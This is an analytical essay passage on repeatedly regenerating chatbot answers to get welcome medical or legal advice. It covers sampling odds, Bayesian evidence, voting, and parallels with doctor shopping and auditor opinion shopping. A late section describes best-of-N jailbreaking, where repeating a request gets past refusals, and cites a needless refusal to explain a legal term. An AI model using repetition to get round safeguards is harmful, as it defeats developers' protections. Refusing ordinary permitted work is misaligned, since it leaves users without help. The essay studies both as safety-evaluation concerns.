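A retry is most likely to change the conclusion when the model is nearly undecided. Two studies of AI graders show this. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a model compared answers from two closely matched chatbots, and 21.2% of its verdicts changed when the researchers reran the same test. The verdicts never changed on questions where one chatbot was plainly better. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model decided whether answers met a set of criteria. Its verdicts changed between runs only on criteria to which it gave, on average, a 40% to 60% probability of being met.

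A user normally can't see those probabilities, and the difficulty of a question is a poor guide to them. Models answered consistently on dilemmas that split physicians, but the models of 2024 often changed their answers on appeals that split judges. Part of this difference may be due to the models being from different generations. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that GPT models' choices about risk generally became more stable with each generation, and that Claude Opus 5's choices were substantially more stable than those of the other models tested. Those choices were between gambles, so the trend may not carry over to medical or legal advice.

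The form of the answer also matters, because a model choosing from a short list has fewer ways to contradict itself than one that must find the problems and suggest what to do about them. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave stable responses 92.3% of the time over 30 runs on multiple-choice and rating questions about two biomedical papers. The medication reviews had no list of answers to choose from, and their details were far less consistent than their yes-or-no verdicts.

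The models' answers seem to stay steady even without an instruction to choose. When Chandak and colleagues told the models only to give medical advice as an experienced physician, about 99% of the responses still recommended one of the two options, and the models were just as consistent. But the question still listed both options, and a patient who types "what should I do about this?" leaves much more room for the answers to vary.

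Web search probably adds some variation, but the evidence is weak, since the triage study found a difference of only 3 patients in 50. The model's answers in that study changed least often, for 3 patients in 50, when it had to work through a nurse's guideline question by question.

The woman with chest pressure is therefore unlikely to get different advice by asking the same question again if the model rates her symptoms as clearly needing a doctor today. Different advice is more likely if her description falls near the boundary between two levels of urgency, and more likely still if she also rewords it. For the man with the settlement, asking again is more likely to add a possible exception to the list than to change a clear no to a yes. Nobody has run either question repeatedly on a current chatbot, and neither person could tell from the first answer how likely the model was to give a different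 one.

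## What is an answer worth as evidence once it has been picked from several?

A welcome answer that turns up on the tenth try is much weaker evidence than the same answer on the first try. How much weaker depends on how often the model gives that answer when it is wrong, and on what the nine earlier answers were.

### How many tries a rare answer takes

In this section, a draw is a single answer from the model, and a minority answer is a conclusion that the model reaches in fewer than half of its draws on a question. If a minority answer has probability *p* of appearing in each draw, and the input and the model stay the same, the chance of missing it *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. On average, it takes 1/*p* draws to appear.

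| Chance in each draw | Within 3 draws | Within 5 draws | Within 10 draws | Within 20 draws | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 20 draws |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 10 draws |
| 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% | 3.3 draws |

Most people need fewer tries than the average in the last column, because a few people need many more. If the minority answer comes up 10% of the time, more than half of people would see it by the seventh try.

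Ruling out a minority answer takes many repetitions. If the model gave a minority answer 26% of the time, a user would still get ten identical answers about 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten identical answers are therefore compatible with a minority rate of up to about 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 identical answers. Someone who gets the same advice ten times has very probably found the model's usual answer, but the model may still give a different one fairly often.

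### What the welcome answer does to the odds

Suppose that, of the people who describe their symptoms the way the woman with chest pressure does, 30% need urgent care. The model's answer is "it can wait" 10% of the time when care is urgent and 80% of the time when it isn't. These figures are invented, and for now each answer counts as a separate piece of evidence.

Of 1,000 such people, 300 need urgent care and 700 don't. If each asks once, 30 of the 300 and 560 of the 700 will read that care can wait. Only 30 of those 590, about 5%, need urgent care. A single welcome answer is evidence here, since it lowers the chance that someone needs urgent care from 30% to about 5%.

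If each person can ask up to ten times, and we learn only whether they got a welcome answer, about 195 of the 300 who need urgent care will get one, as will practically all of the 700 who don't. The chance that someone with a welcome answer needs urgent care is then 195 out of 895, or 22%. The welcome answer is weak evidence, because most people would have got one whether or not they needed urgent care.

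The full record of answers is more informative. By Bayes' rule, each new answer multiplies the odds that care is urgent by how likely that answer is if care is urgent, divided by how likely it is if care is not urgent. A warning multiplies the odds by 4.5 (90% divided by 20%), and a welcome answer divides them by 8. The odds start at 3 to 7, so after one warning and then a welcome answer, the chance that the woman needs urgent care is 19%. If two warnings come before the welcome answer, the chance is 52%, and if three do, it is 83%. After nine warnings and a welcome answer, the odds that she needs urgent care are about 40,000 to 1.

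The 22% is an average over all these cases. About two thirds of the people who found a welcome answer got it on the first try, and few of them were in danger. Someone who sees only a screenshot of the welcome answer can't tell whether the person who got it did so on the first try or after reading nine warnings.

### Ten draws are not ten opinions

The odds of 40,000 to 1 are far too high for a real chatbot, because they assume that each draw has an independent chance of being wrong about the patient. Every draw comes from the same model given the same description, so whatever caused an error in one draw will probably cause it again in others.

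An error rate of 10% could mean that the model is wrong in one draw out of ten on every urgent case, or that it is wrong in every draw on one urgent case out of ten, perhaps because those patients describe their symptoms unusually. If all its errors were consistent in the second way, and its warnings to people who could wait were just as consistent, asking again would add no information. The chance of urgency would be 66% after ten warnings, the same as after one. After ten welcome answers it would still be 5%, but if the errors were independent, it would be below one in a billion.

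Real models probably fall somewhere between these extremes. By drawing repeatedly, the woman therefore learns more about how the model tends to answer than about her heart. After nine warnings and one welcome answer, she knows the model tends strongly toward sending her to a doctor. To know how far to trust that tendency, she would need information from outside the model, such as its record with similar patients.

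A formula gives a rough idea of how much the overlap between attempts reduces their value as evidence. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, says *N* attempts are worth *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors of any two attempts. If the correlation is 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent ones and ten are worth 2.7. More attempts can never raise the total above 1/*ρ*, which is about 3.3 in this case. With a correlation of only 0.1, according to *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones. These correlations are illustrations, and the actual figure for medical or legal advice is unknown.

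A model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats in all 15 further samples, even if the wording changes. In a much smaller check, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) took 17 errors made by a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model and generated three more answers to each question. For six of the errors, all three new answers supported the mistake.

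### Does it matter why someone stops asking?

The calculation for nine warnings and a welcome answer did not depend on why the woman stopped. If she had decided beforehand to ask exactly ten times, and the welcome answer happened to come last, the odds would have been the same. Under what statisticians call the stopping rule principle, the same data should count as the same evidence, whatever rule decided when to stop collecting it. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces the principle to the statistician George Barnard's work in the 1940s.

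*Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (Gandenberger, 2017) gives a short proof. The probability of the woman's whole record is the probability of each answer multiplied by the probability that she went on, or stopped, after reading it. Because her decisions depend only on what she has read, the same answers would make her just as likely to stop whether or not her case was urgent, so the probabilities of going on or stopping cancel out. Asking repeatedly therefore does not harm the evidence if she counts every answer, and the harm in answer shopping comes from discarding some of them.

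Gandenberger also cites a general limit on misleading evidence. If one hypothesis is true, the chance that an experiment will ever favor a false rival by a factor of *k* is at most 1/*k*. In the invented example with independent errors, suppose the woman needs urgent care. If she counts every answer, the chance that her tally will ever favor waiting by 8 to 1 is at most one in eight. If she discards the warnings, a single welcome answer will seem to favor waiting by 8 to 1, and she is almost certain to get one eventually.

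The principle is controversial. Leonard Savage, an influential Bayesian, wrote that he first considered it "patently wrong" and later "patently right", according to *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018). Many critics are frequentists, who judge a method by how often it would mislead people who used it repeatedly. One of their complaints, according to the blog post *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), is that ratios like the 4.5 and 8 above only compare how well two hypotheses fit the data and leave out how reliable the method was.

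Gandenberger illustrates the dispute with two scientists testing the same drug. One keeps adding patients until the results favor the drug or the money runs out, while the other fixes the number of patients in advance. By chance, they treat the same patients and get the same results. It seems wrong to trust both sets of results equally, since the first scientist's method is more likely to make a useless drug look good. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, defends a version of this objection called the foregone conclusions argument, which holds that under the stopping rule principle, highly unreliable experiments receive full credit.

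Gandenberger replies that the evidence is equally strong in both cases, but that a regulator may still have good reason to penalize the first scientist, because otherwise others will copy the method. That reason doesn't apply when nobody else will respond to the decision. In the paper's extreme example, the last survivor of an apocalypse finds the drug and one of the reports, and should ignore the stopping rule. A woman reading her own complete chat history is in much the same position. An insurer or court that regularly received chatbot answers as support for people's claims would be more like the regulator.

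Some Bayesians also have doubts. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeated a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder that collected data until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or it had 25 observations. The calculated odds remained accurate, but they could become unreliable in variations that used default priors, which are starting assumptions that analysts choose for convenience and may not believe. The woman has a similar problem because she doesn't know the 10% and 80% in the example. If she guesses them badly, even a complete tally will mislead her.

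The decision to stop can also carry information. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) calls a stopping rule informative if it depends on the truth in some way other than through the data. If the woman stops asking because the pressure has become unbearable, her stopping gives information about her condition that the answers don't contain. In Gandenberger's example, which is closer to answer shopping, a regulator who suspects that a scientist has hidden an unfavorable pilot study should also draw conclusions from the choice of stopping rule. Similarly, a relative who receives a reassuring screenshot from someone known for asking repeatedly has reason to suspect that some answers are missing.

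None of these objections makes it safe to discard answers. By the frequentist standard, keeping only a welcome answer is a very unreliable method. In the invented example, of the people who need urgent care, it would falsely reassure 65% within ten tries, compared with 10% if they asked once. Keeping a full tally has a practical weakness, though, because it relies on people to weigh the answers fairly. The participants in the factory experiment described earlier saw all the evidence and still gave too much weight to the part they liked.

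Selection matters less when an answer contains something the user can check. Suppose the man with the settlement asks six times, and the last answer names a rule that lets courts reopen agreements obtained by fraud. Whether the rule exists doesn't depend on how many answers he read before finding it, so he can treat the answer as a lead, but he needs to look the rule up. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access and found that only about half of the legal provisions they cited were correct. The rest were the wrong provision or didn't exist. Even if the rule is real, he still has to find out whether it covers his case, and on that question the chatbot's answer is no better as evidence than it was before he checked.

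### Counting every draw

Aggregation combines all the answers instead of choosing one. In the best-known method, self-consistency, software generates several answers to a question and returns the most common conclusion. An answer the user likes then counts the same as any other.

Voting over 40 answers raised an older Google model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The explanation, which goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, is that voting amplifies whichever answer the model already favors. If a question has two possible answers and each independent vote is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 votes is right about 75% of the time. But if each vote is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

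When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the votes. If a model is right 30% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over many different numbers, the right answer will still usually get the most votes. The woman, however, can only be told to see a doctor today or to wait, so all the wrong votes go to the same answer. Voting therefore helps her only if the model is right more than half the time on her particular description, and shared errors may prevent this. *Odds Law* shows that if these errors never push the chance of a right vote below one half, the majority still converges on the truth, but more slowly. If they sometimes do, some risk of error can remain no matter how many votes there are.

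*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. A vote over 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Voting still raised average accuracy by a few percentage points, because the gains on the other questions were larger. Both models did poorly on the 198 questions, and one was barely better than guessing, so voting should lower accuracy on fewer questions for current chatbots.

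Stronger models also have less to gain from voting across several answers. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that using 15 answers per question raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on a mathematics test only from 98% to 99.6%. In medicine, gains can be small even when models have plenty of room to improve. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested voting on 200 radiology questions, with 20 answers per question for most models. Average accuracy across eight models rose from 79.3% to 80.0%, and the rate of errors that could seriously harm a patient fell from 9.4% to 9.1%.

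Better information helped much more. When Wind and colleagues gave 34 models a short explanation written by a clinician, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so extra information could not be expected to help more than this. Even so, the woman would probably gain more by adding her blood pressure and medical history to one question than by asking the original 20 times.

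### When the answers agree and are wrong

Even if voting rarely changes the answer, the amount of agreement gives some indication of how far to trust it. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on several versions of each of 800 financial questions, such as paraphrases or the same options in a different order. By their counts, answers that stayed largely the same across versions were wrong about 6% of the time, and the others about 34% of the time. But most answers were consistent, so 60% of all the errors were among the consistent ones. In more than three quarters of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

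Agreement among repeated answers is weaker evidence on harder questions. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small open model answer each medical exam question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 59% of the questions in a standard collection, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a collection of expert-level questions, where the model did little better than guessing, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

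Agreement among a more capable model's answers isn't necessarily better evidence that they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer more consistently than a smaller model in its family, but was no more accurate. When at least 80% of its answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Some of this agreement may have come from a tendency to pick options in particular positions in the list, since accuracy fell when Ding shuffled them. A few of the answer keys may also have been wrong.

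Reasoning at length before answering seems to make a model's mistakes rarer but more repetitive. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the same open models with reasoning switched on and off. On science questions with four options, the chance that two wrong answers from the larger model would match rose from 61% to 74% with reasoning. Picking the most common of several answers didn't become much less useful overall, because the model also made fewer mistakes. But a user who gets a wrong answer from a model that reasons is less likely to discover the mistake by asking again.

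A second chatbot's answer is only partly independent of the first's. Zhang and colleagues found that their two models shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would have by chance. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got the same 14 science questions wrong. They chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about five expected from each model's usual choices. Wind and colleagues also tried votes among three different models. Without extra information, all three chose the same wrong answer on about 6% of the radiology questions, and the vote did slightly worse on average than the best of the three models alone.

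Searching for evidence against an answer can expose errors that repeating the question misses. When all eight answers agreed, Wang and colleagues had the system search medical texts for material that contradicted them, then answer again using what it found. Wrong answers changed 14% to 26.5% of the time, depending on the test, and correct ones only 3.3% to 5.5%. Most of the wrong answers did not change, so an answer that stays the same after this search may still be wrong.

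## How far does the comparison with doctor shopping hold?

Answer shopping shares a motive with one kind of doctor shopping, in which a patient who dislikes one doctor's opinion looks for another doctor who will say something more welcome. It has less in common with the other kind, in which a patient collects prescriptions for the same drug from several doctors. Both kinds of doctor shopping require a new doctor for each attempt, while someone who regenerates an answer asks the same model again.

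### Two kinds of doctor shopping

Sansone and Sansone (2012) reviewed the research and found two meanings of "doctor shopping" in use. Some researchers apply the term to patients who change doctors during one illness without a referral. Others apply it only to patients who go to several doctors for controlled drugs, such as opioid painkillers, and one definition also requires that the patients intend to deceive the doctors.

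The rate of doctor shopping in the review's studies varies with the definition and the patients, from 6.3% of patients with upper respiratory infections to 56% of family-medicine outpatients. A Canadian study that required visits to at least three places of care found a rate of 18%, while one in Hong Kong that counted any change of doctor without a referral found 40%. A later review of 43 papers, *Characteristics of Doctor-Shoppers* (2019), gives rates from 0.5% of opioid users in the United States to 25% of patients at general practices in Japan.

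These definitions count visits and ignore why the patient stopped seeing new doctors. Someone who saw three doctors, and believed the third because only that doctor ordered a blood test, could count as a doctor shopper. Patients in Sansone and Sansone's review changed doctors because of long waits, inconvenient hours, rushed appointments and symptoms that didn't go away. Some didn't believe the diagnosis, which is closer to answer shopping, but they may have been right. The share of patients who kept going until a doctor agreed with them is presumably well below the reported rates of doctor shopping.

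The nearest thing to a study of that group is a survey of 93 Austrian clinical psychologists, reported in *Increasing self- and desired psychiatric diagnoses among emerging adults* (Neumann, Steiner-Hofbauer and colleagues, 2025). Seventy of them said patients now came hoping for a particular diagnosis more often than before, most commonly attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. When the assessment didn't support it, some patients rejected the result, criticized the psychologist or went "diagnosis shopping". The psychologists thought these patients mainly wanted relief from guilt, confirmation of an identity or social recognition. The survey recorded psychologists' impressions and did not count patients. The researchers emailed about 5,500 psychologists, and those who had noticed a change may have been more likely to reply.

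Patients who persist are sometimes right. *Medical gas-lighting, diagnostic odyssey and self-advocacy among women with premenstrual dysphoric disorder* also uses the term "diagnosis shopping", but for women who saw several professionals before anyone recognized their severe premenstrual disorder. One woman in Romania said that a gynecologist had never heard of it and that a psychiatrist told her it wasn't a real diagnosis, then admitted not having read the diagnostic manual since its third edition. She had a good reason to discount those opinions, whether or not she liked them.

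Drug seeking is easier to measure, because pharmacies keep records. McDonald and Carlson (2013), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by "Doctor Shoppers"*, analyzed 146 million opioid prescriptions that US pharmacies filled in 2008. They used a statistical model to sort buyers into three groups by number of prescribers. The most extreme group, 0.7% of buyers, averaged 32 prescriptions from 10 prescribers. McDonald and Carlson presumed that these buyers were doctor shoppers, but cautioned that they could be certain about very few of them. Some may have been in real pain and had badly coordinated care.

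In *Systematic assessment of non-medical use of prescription drugs using doctor-shopping indicators*, Soeiro, Pradel and colleagues (2023) measured doctor shopping in France by looking for overlapping prescriptions from different doctors. The share of the opioid oxycodone that patients obtained this way rose from 0.71% in 2010 to 1.41% in 2019.

### What a second opinion adds

People who seek a second opinion often hope for a different answer too. Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues (2021), in *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, reviewed 33 studies of patients who had asked for one themselves. At a neurology clinic, 59% of these patients hoped for a different diagnosis or treatment. At an eye hospital, 41% came because their first doctor had said nothing could be done or the outlook was poor. Hoping for a different answer doesn't make someone a doctor shopper if they will also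 listen to a second doctor who agrees with the first.

It is less clear whether patients do weigh both opinions. In an Israeli survey, 91% of people who had sought a second opinion preferred it to the first. The second doctor may have been better, or at least more patient, since dissatisfaction with the first doctor's communication was a common reason for seeking another opinion. But people who wanted a different answer and got one would also say they preferred it, and none of the 33 studies had a control group that could help separate these explanations.

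Second opinions quite often clarify or change a diagnosis. In a US program covered by the review, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis for 57% of patients, clarified it for 17% and changed it for 15%. A better-known study, *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017), compared the diagnoses of 286 patients before and after primary care clinics referred them to specialists at the Mayo Clinic, a large US medical center. The final diagnosis was the same as the original for 12% of patients, more precise for 66% and distinctly different for 21%.

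The Mayo Clinic announced that as many as 88% of patients seeking a second opinion received a new or refined diagnosis, though most of these were refined rather than new. The cases were also unusually difficult, because clinicians tend to refer patients whose problems they can't explain. The study doesn't measure how often doctor shopping changes a diagnosis, since the clinicians decided whom to refer.

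The Mayo findings are even less of a reason to regenerate a chatbot's answer. The doctors had specialist knowledge and could examine the patients and order tests, and regenerating an answer adds none of these. Costs were highest for patients whose diagnosis changed, which suggests that extra tests or visits contributed to the new diagnosis.

### Doctors and chatbots compared

The two kinds of doctor shopping differ from each other as well as from answer shopping.

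| | Several doctors for one drug | Several doctors for one illness | Regenerating a chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each attempt | An appointment and often a fee | An appointment and often a fee | A few seconds |
| Independence | A different person each time | A different person each time | The same model with the same input |
| What a welcome answer provides | A prescription | An opinion, perhaps with treatment | Information |
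| Shared records | Prescription databases in many places | Depends on the health system | One company's logs, not usually shared with others |
| Knowledge of earlier answers | From the database or the patient | From medical records or the patient | None |
| Accountability | A licensed doctor | A licensed doctor | No licensed adviser, and unsettled legal liability |

Time and money limit how long anyone can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of producing the wanted answer, it takes ten attempts on average. For a patient, that could mean ten appointments, with as many prescribers as McDonald and Carlson's presumed doctor shoppers used in a year. A chatbot user can read ten answers in a few minutes. But cost also keeps people from getting genuine second opinions. Greenfield and colleagues found that patients who sought one tended to have more education and higher incomes, so the people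 most tempted to ask a chatbot again may be those who can't afford another doctor.

A new doctor is also more likely than a regenerated answer to disagree with the previous opinion, at least on difficult questions such as the medical dilemmas described earlier. A patient who visits several doctors may therefore need fewer attempts to get the opinion they want, and that opinion is better evidence than a regenerated answer, because the new doctor may notice something the others missed.

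The comparison with drug seeking is weakest on what the person gains. A patient who wants opioids needs a doctor's permission, and the pharmacy will fill the prescription whether or not the patient believes the doctor. The woman needs nobody's permission to stay home, so a welcome answer can affect what she does only if she believes it or shows it to someone else who does. Answer shopping is most likely to mislead the person doing it, whereas a drug seeker misleads the doctor.

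Both practices depend on the adviser having no record of earlier advice, but the record is missing for different reasons. According to McDonald and Carlson, doctors without shared records often have to rely on what new patients tell them, and patients can avoid detection by using different pharmacies and paying cash. Among adults in the most extreme group, those who ever paid cash averaged about 15 prescribers in ten months, compared with about 8 for those who always used insurance. By contrast, one company runs a chat app and may have every answer in its logs, but the model doesn't receive the earlier ones.

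### One considered opinion

When a doctor tells the woman to come in today, she can assume that the doctor has thought about her symptoms, knows enough to judge them and would defend the advice to a colleague. Similarly, a lawyer who tells the man that his settlement is final vouches that they have read the release and know the relevant law. Each gives a considered opinion and accepts responsibility for it, though neither promises to be right.

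A change of opinion therefore calls for a reason. If the doctor tells the woman at nine o'clock to come in and five minutes later says she can wait, she will want to know what changed. Perhaps the doctor has just read the results of last week's heart scan, or had misheard how long the pressure lasted. Given a reason like that, the woman can judge whether it makes sense and, if it does, replace the first opinion with the second. If the doctor has no reason, the woman should trust both opinions less.

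Regenerating an answer can change the conclusion for no reason. Each answer may give good reasons for its own conclusion, as the legal expert found when reading contradictory answers about split appeals, but those reasons don't explain why the conclusion changed. Pasting both answers into a chat and asking what changed may not help much, because the model will probably write a plausible explanation that is itself just another sample. The real cause may have been the random choice of one early word.

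An answer produced this way can still meet part of the professional standard. If the model would reach the same conclusion in 99 answers out of 100, a single answer represents its judgment well, whether or not that judgment is correct. If the answers would split 60 to 40, a confident answer in either direction is misleading. A doctor that undecided ought to say the case is close. A chatbot could say so too, and might do it consistently even though its choice between the two options varies.

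A doctor's continuing responsibility for advice is harder to reproduce in a chatbot. A doctor who realizes overnight that the advice was wrong can and should call the patient. An ordinary chatbot doesn't review yesterday's answers unless the user returns to them.

A skeptic could reply that the professions also fall short of this ideal, since their members disagree too. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* describes one study in which the first and second opinions gave the same diagnosis for only 53% of patients and agreed on the need for surgery for 34%. In another study, 96% of the diagnoses matched. A patient who sees one surgeon gets one of several possible opinions and may never learn about the others. The same surgeon might also have given different advice on a less tiring day, but the patient can't repeat the appointment to find out. On this view, the regenerate button only reveals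 a kind of variation that has always existed in doctors' advice.

That is a good argument against treating one doctor's word as final, but it doesn't make the two cases equivalent. A doctor who has contradicted an earlier opinion can check the notes, admit the inconsistency and decide which advice should stand, and the patient is entitled to expect this. Taking responsibility for a change in advice matters more than never changing it, and a chatbot that regenerates an answer can't take responsibility for the previous one in this way.

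### Prescription databases

Doctor shopping for drugs works because one prescriber doesn't know what the others are prescribing, as *Early Detection of Prescription Drug Abuse Using Doctor Shopping Monitoring* explains. US states therefore set up prescription drug monitoring programs, databases of the controlled drugs each patient has received. A doctor can check a patient's history before writing a prescription and refuse if it shows many other prescribers.

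For years, few doctors checked prescription monitoring records. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) reports that fewer than one in ten Florida physicians had created a login a year after the state's voluntary program began. When New York made checks compulsory in 2013, searches rose from fewer than 400 a day to more than 40,000.

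Buchmueller and Carey used this difference to test whether the databases worked. They followed the prescriptions of a 5% sample of people covered by Medicare, the US public insurance program for older and disabled people, from 2007 to 2013. They then compared changes in the ten states that had made checks compulsory in at least some circumstances with changes in other states.

Prescription databases had no detectable effect on misuse when doctors could ignore them. Requiring doctors to check them cut the share of opioid patients with five or more prescribers in half a year by 8%, and the share using five or more pharmacies by more than 15%. The version published in 2018 reports the same contrast between compulsory and voluntary programs. About 2.3% of opioid patients had five or more prescribers, so an 8% fall would bring the share down to only about 2.1%.

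The checks seem to have discouraged some attempts as well as blocking others. The share of opioid patients who made four or more visits to new doctors in half a year fell by 15%, and this count included visits that didn't lead to a prescription. But people in states with compulsory checks also got more of their opioids from prescribers in other states, whose databases were mostly separate. Opioid poisonings didn't fall by a statistically significant amount.

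A chatbot company could copy the record-keeping fairly easily by giving the model the answers a user has already received, but the refusal that makes the record useful would be harder to copy. A doctor who sees ten other prescribers in the record can withhold the drug, while a chatbot that declined to answer a sixth time would withhold only more text. The user could also open a rival chatbot, which is much easier than driving to another state. And the databases give doctors information they lack, whereas the woman has already read the warnings and disregards them.

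### Companies that shop for an auditor

Accounting has a closer parallel, because the client wants an opinion. US public companies must have independent accountants audit their financial statements, but each company chooses and pays its own auditor. A company can abuse this choice by opinion shopping. According to *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping* (Rietberg, 1988), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, defined this as changing accountants to get one who will interpret the accounting rules in a way that hides what really happened.

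In Rietberg's invented example, a manufacturer wants to keep costly research from hurting its reported results, so it plans to move the work to a new subsidiary and sell the shares to outside investors. Its auditors insist on including the subsidiary in the company's accounts. The manufacturer replaces them with a second firm that is willing to leave the subsidiary out.

Accountants defended such consultations by comparing them to second medical opinions. Rietberg rejects the comparison for two reasons. First, patients seek a second opinion to learn about their real condition, while a company shopping for an audit opinion already knows the answer it wants. Second, a medical opinion mainly affects the patient, while an audit opinion is for investors and lenders, who rely on it because they don't know the company as well as its managers do.

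The first reason applies to answer shopping, except that the man who wants to reopen his settlement may not know the right answer and may talk himself into the one he wants. The second reason applies only if he passes the answer on. He is more like the manufacturer if he puts it in a letter to the insurer to support his claim, but if he uses it to decide whether to hire a lawyer, a mistake mainly harms him.

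The SEC's remedy was disclosure. From 1974, companies had to report the resignation or dismissal of an auditor and any disagreements with it. In 1978 the SEC complained that some companies reported no disagreements when their former auditors said there had been some. In 1985 it asked for comments on three stronger rules. The strictest would have required a company to disclose every request for another accountant's opinion, even if it kept its auditor. Most responses were hostile, and that proposal was the least popular. The SEC adopted a variation of its proposals in 1988.

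Current rules require a company to report a change of auditor within four business days and state whether there were disagreements, according to Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*. The company must also ask the departing auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account, and publish the letter. According to *Item 4.01 Content Requirements of SEC Form 8-K Filings*, the company must also disclose whether it consulted the new auditor beforehand on issues like those it had discussed with the old one.

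Opinion shopping seems to have remained common. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) describes a study estimating that 57% of about 3,560 financially distressed US companies had shopped for an opinion. Only 16% of the shoppers received a warning that they might not stay in business, compared with 28% of the others. Among 142 companies that went bankrupt, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19% of the others. Shopping dropped sharply from 2004 to 2006, after stronger oversight of auditors began in 2003, but then returned to its earlier level.

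The 57% is uncertain because the researchers couldn't observe motives. They counted a company as a shopper if it kept or replaced its auditor in line with whichever choice their model linked to a better chance of avoiding a warning. A company that kept its auditor to save money could have counted too. The study also didn't test whether the 1988 rules reduced opinion shopping, which might have been even more common without them.

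Disclosure of this kind needs an event to report, such as a change of auditor, which is hard to hide. It also needs a former adviser who can contradict the client's account, and investors or regulators who will read the disclosure. Regenerating an answer involves no change of adviser, so there is no former adviser to object. The woman deciding whether to stay home also doesn't have to disclose anything to anyone. The rule would be easier to adapt to the man's letter, because the insurer could ask how many answers he had read before choosing that one. But unless the app had kept a record of the others, the insurer would have to take his word for the number.

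## How does it resemble repeated attempts to get past AI safeguards?

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and some people try to get around the refusals. Repeating a request raises the chance that a model will answer it at least once, even if it usually refuses. Researchers call an attack that relies on this "best-of-N jailbreaking."

Answer shopping works the same way. The developer judges the chatbot on its typical answers, while the user keeps the most favorable one. A failure that is rare in any one answer becomes likely over many tries, as the formula for repeated draws showed. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, points out that if testers ask only once, a model that refuses the first time but sometimes complies when asked again looks as safe as one that always refuses. A test that asks only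 once about the symptoms of the woman with chest pressure can likewise miss an unsafe answer that appears only on some tries.

### Refusals and honest judgments

People who attack a safeguard know that the developer doesn't want the model to answer, whereas the woman is asking a question that the chatbot is meant to answer, and she may believe whatever she reads last. The harm usually falls on different people too. Someone who extracts dangerous instructions may hurt strangers, while bad medical advice mostly hurts the person who asked for it. Bad legal advice is more likely to affect others, since a man who reopens a settled case because of a chatbot's advice also takes up the insurer's and the court's time.

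Attackers can usually see at once whether the model refused, even if they can't tell whether its answer is accurate. The woman gets fluent advice whether it is right or wrong. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) cites research showing that current models state right and wrong medical answers with nearly identical confidence. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people looking up information with a chatbot, those who trusted the chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Trusting the chatbot therefore can't help the woman choose between two contradictory answers.

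The most important difference is what the user is trying to change. A refusal applies a rule about what the model should output, so any answer that complies with the request breaks the rule. "See a doctor today" is a judgment about the woman's health, and "it can wait" might be the better judgment, so getting the second answer after the first doesn't necessarily mean a safeguard has failed.

A retry's resemblance to an attack is a poor measure of its danger. Suppose the man with the settlement asks what "release" means in his agreement, and the chatbot declines because it can't give legal advice. He presses the button and gets a plain explanation. Like an attacker, he has got past a refusal by repetition, but the refusal was needless, the explanation harms nobody, and he can check it in a legal dictionary. The woman who retries after a sound warning gets past no refusal, yet her retry is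 more dangerous because she may stay home with a heart attack.

### Scoring the worst answer

A test that scores typical answers will overrate a chatbot for a user who might keep the worst of ten answers. A worst-of-*k* score counts only the worst of *k* answers to the same question. OpenAI included one in HealthBench, a test of health conversations released in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic scenarios, and GPT-4.1 graded the models' answers using about 48,000 criteria.

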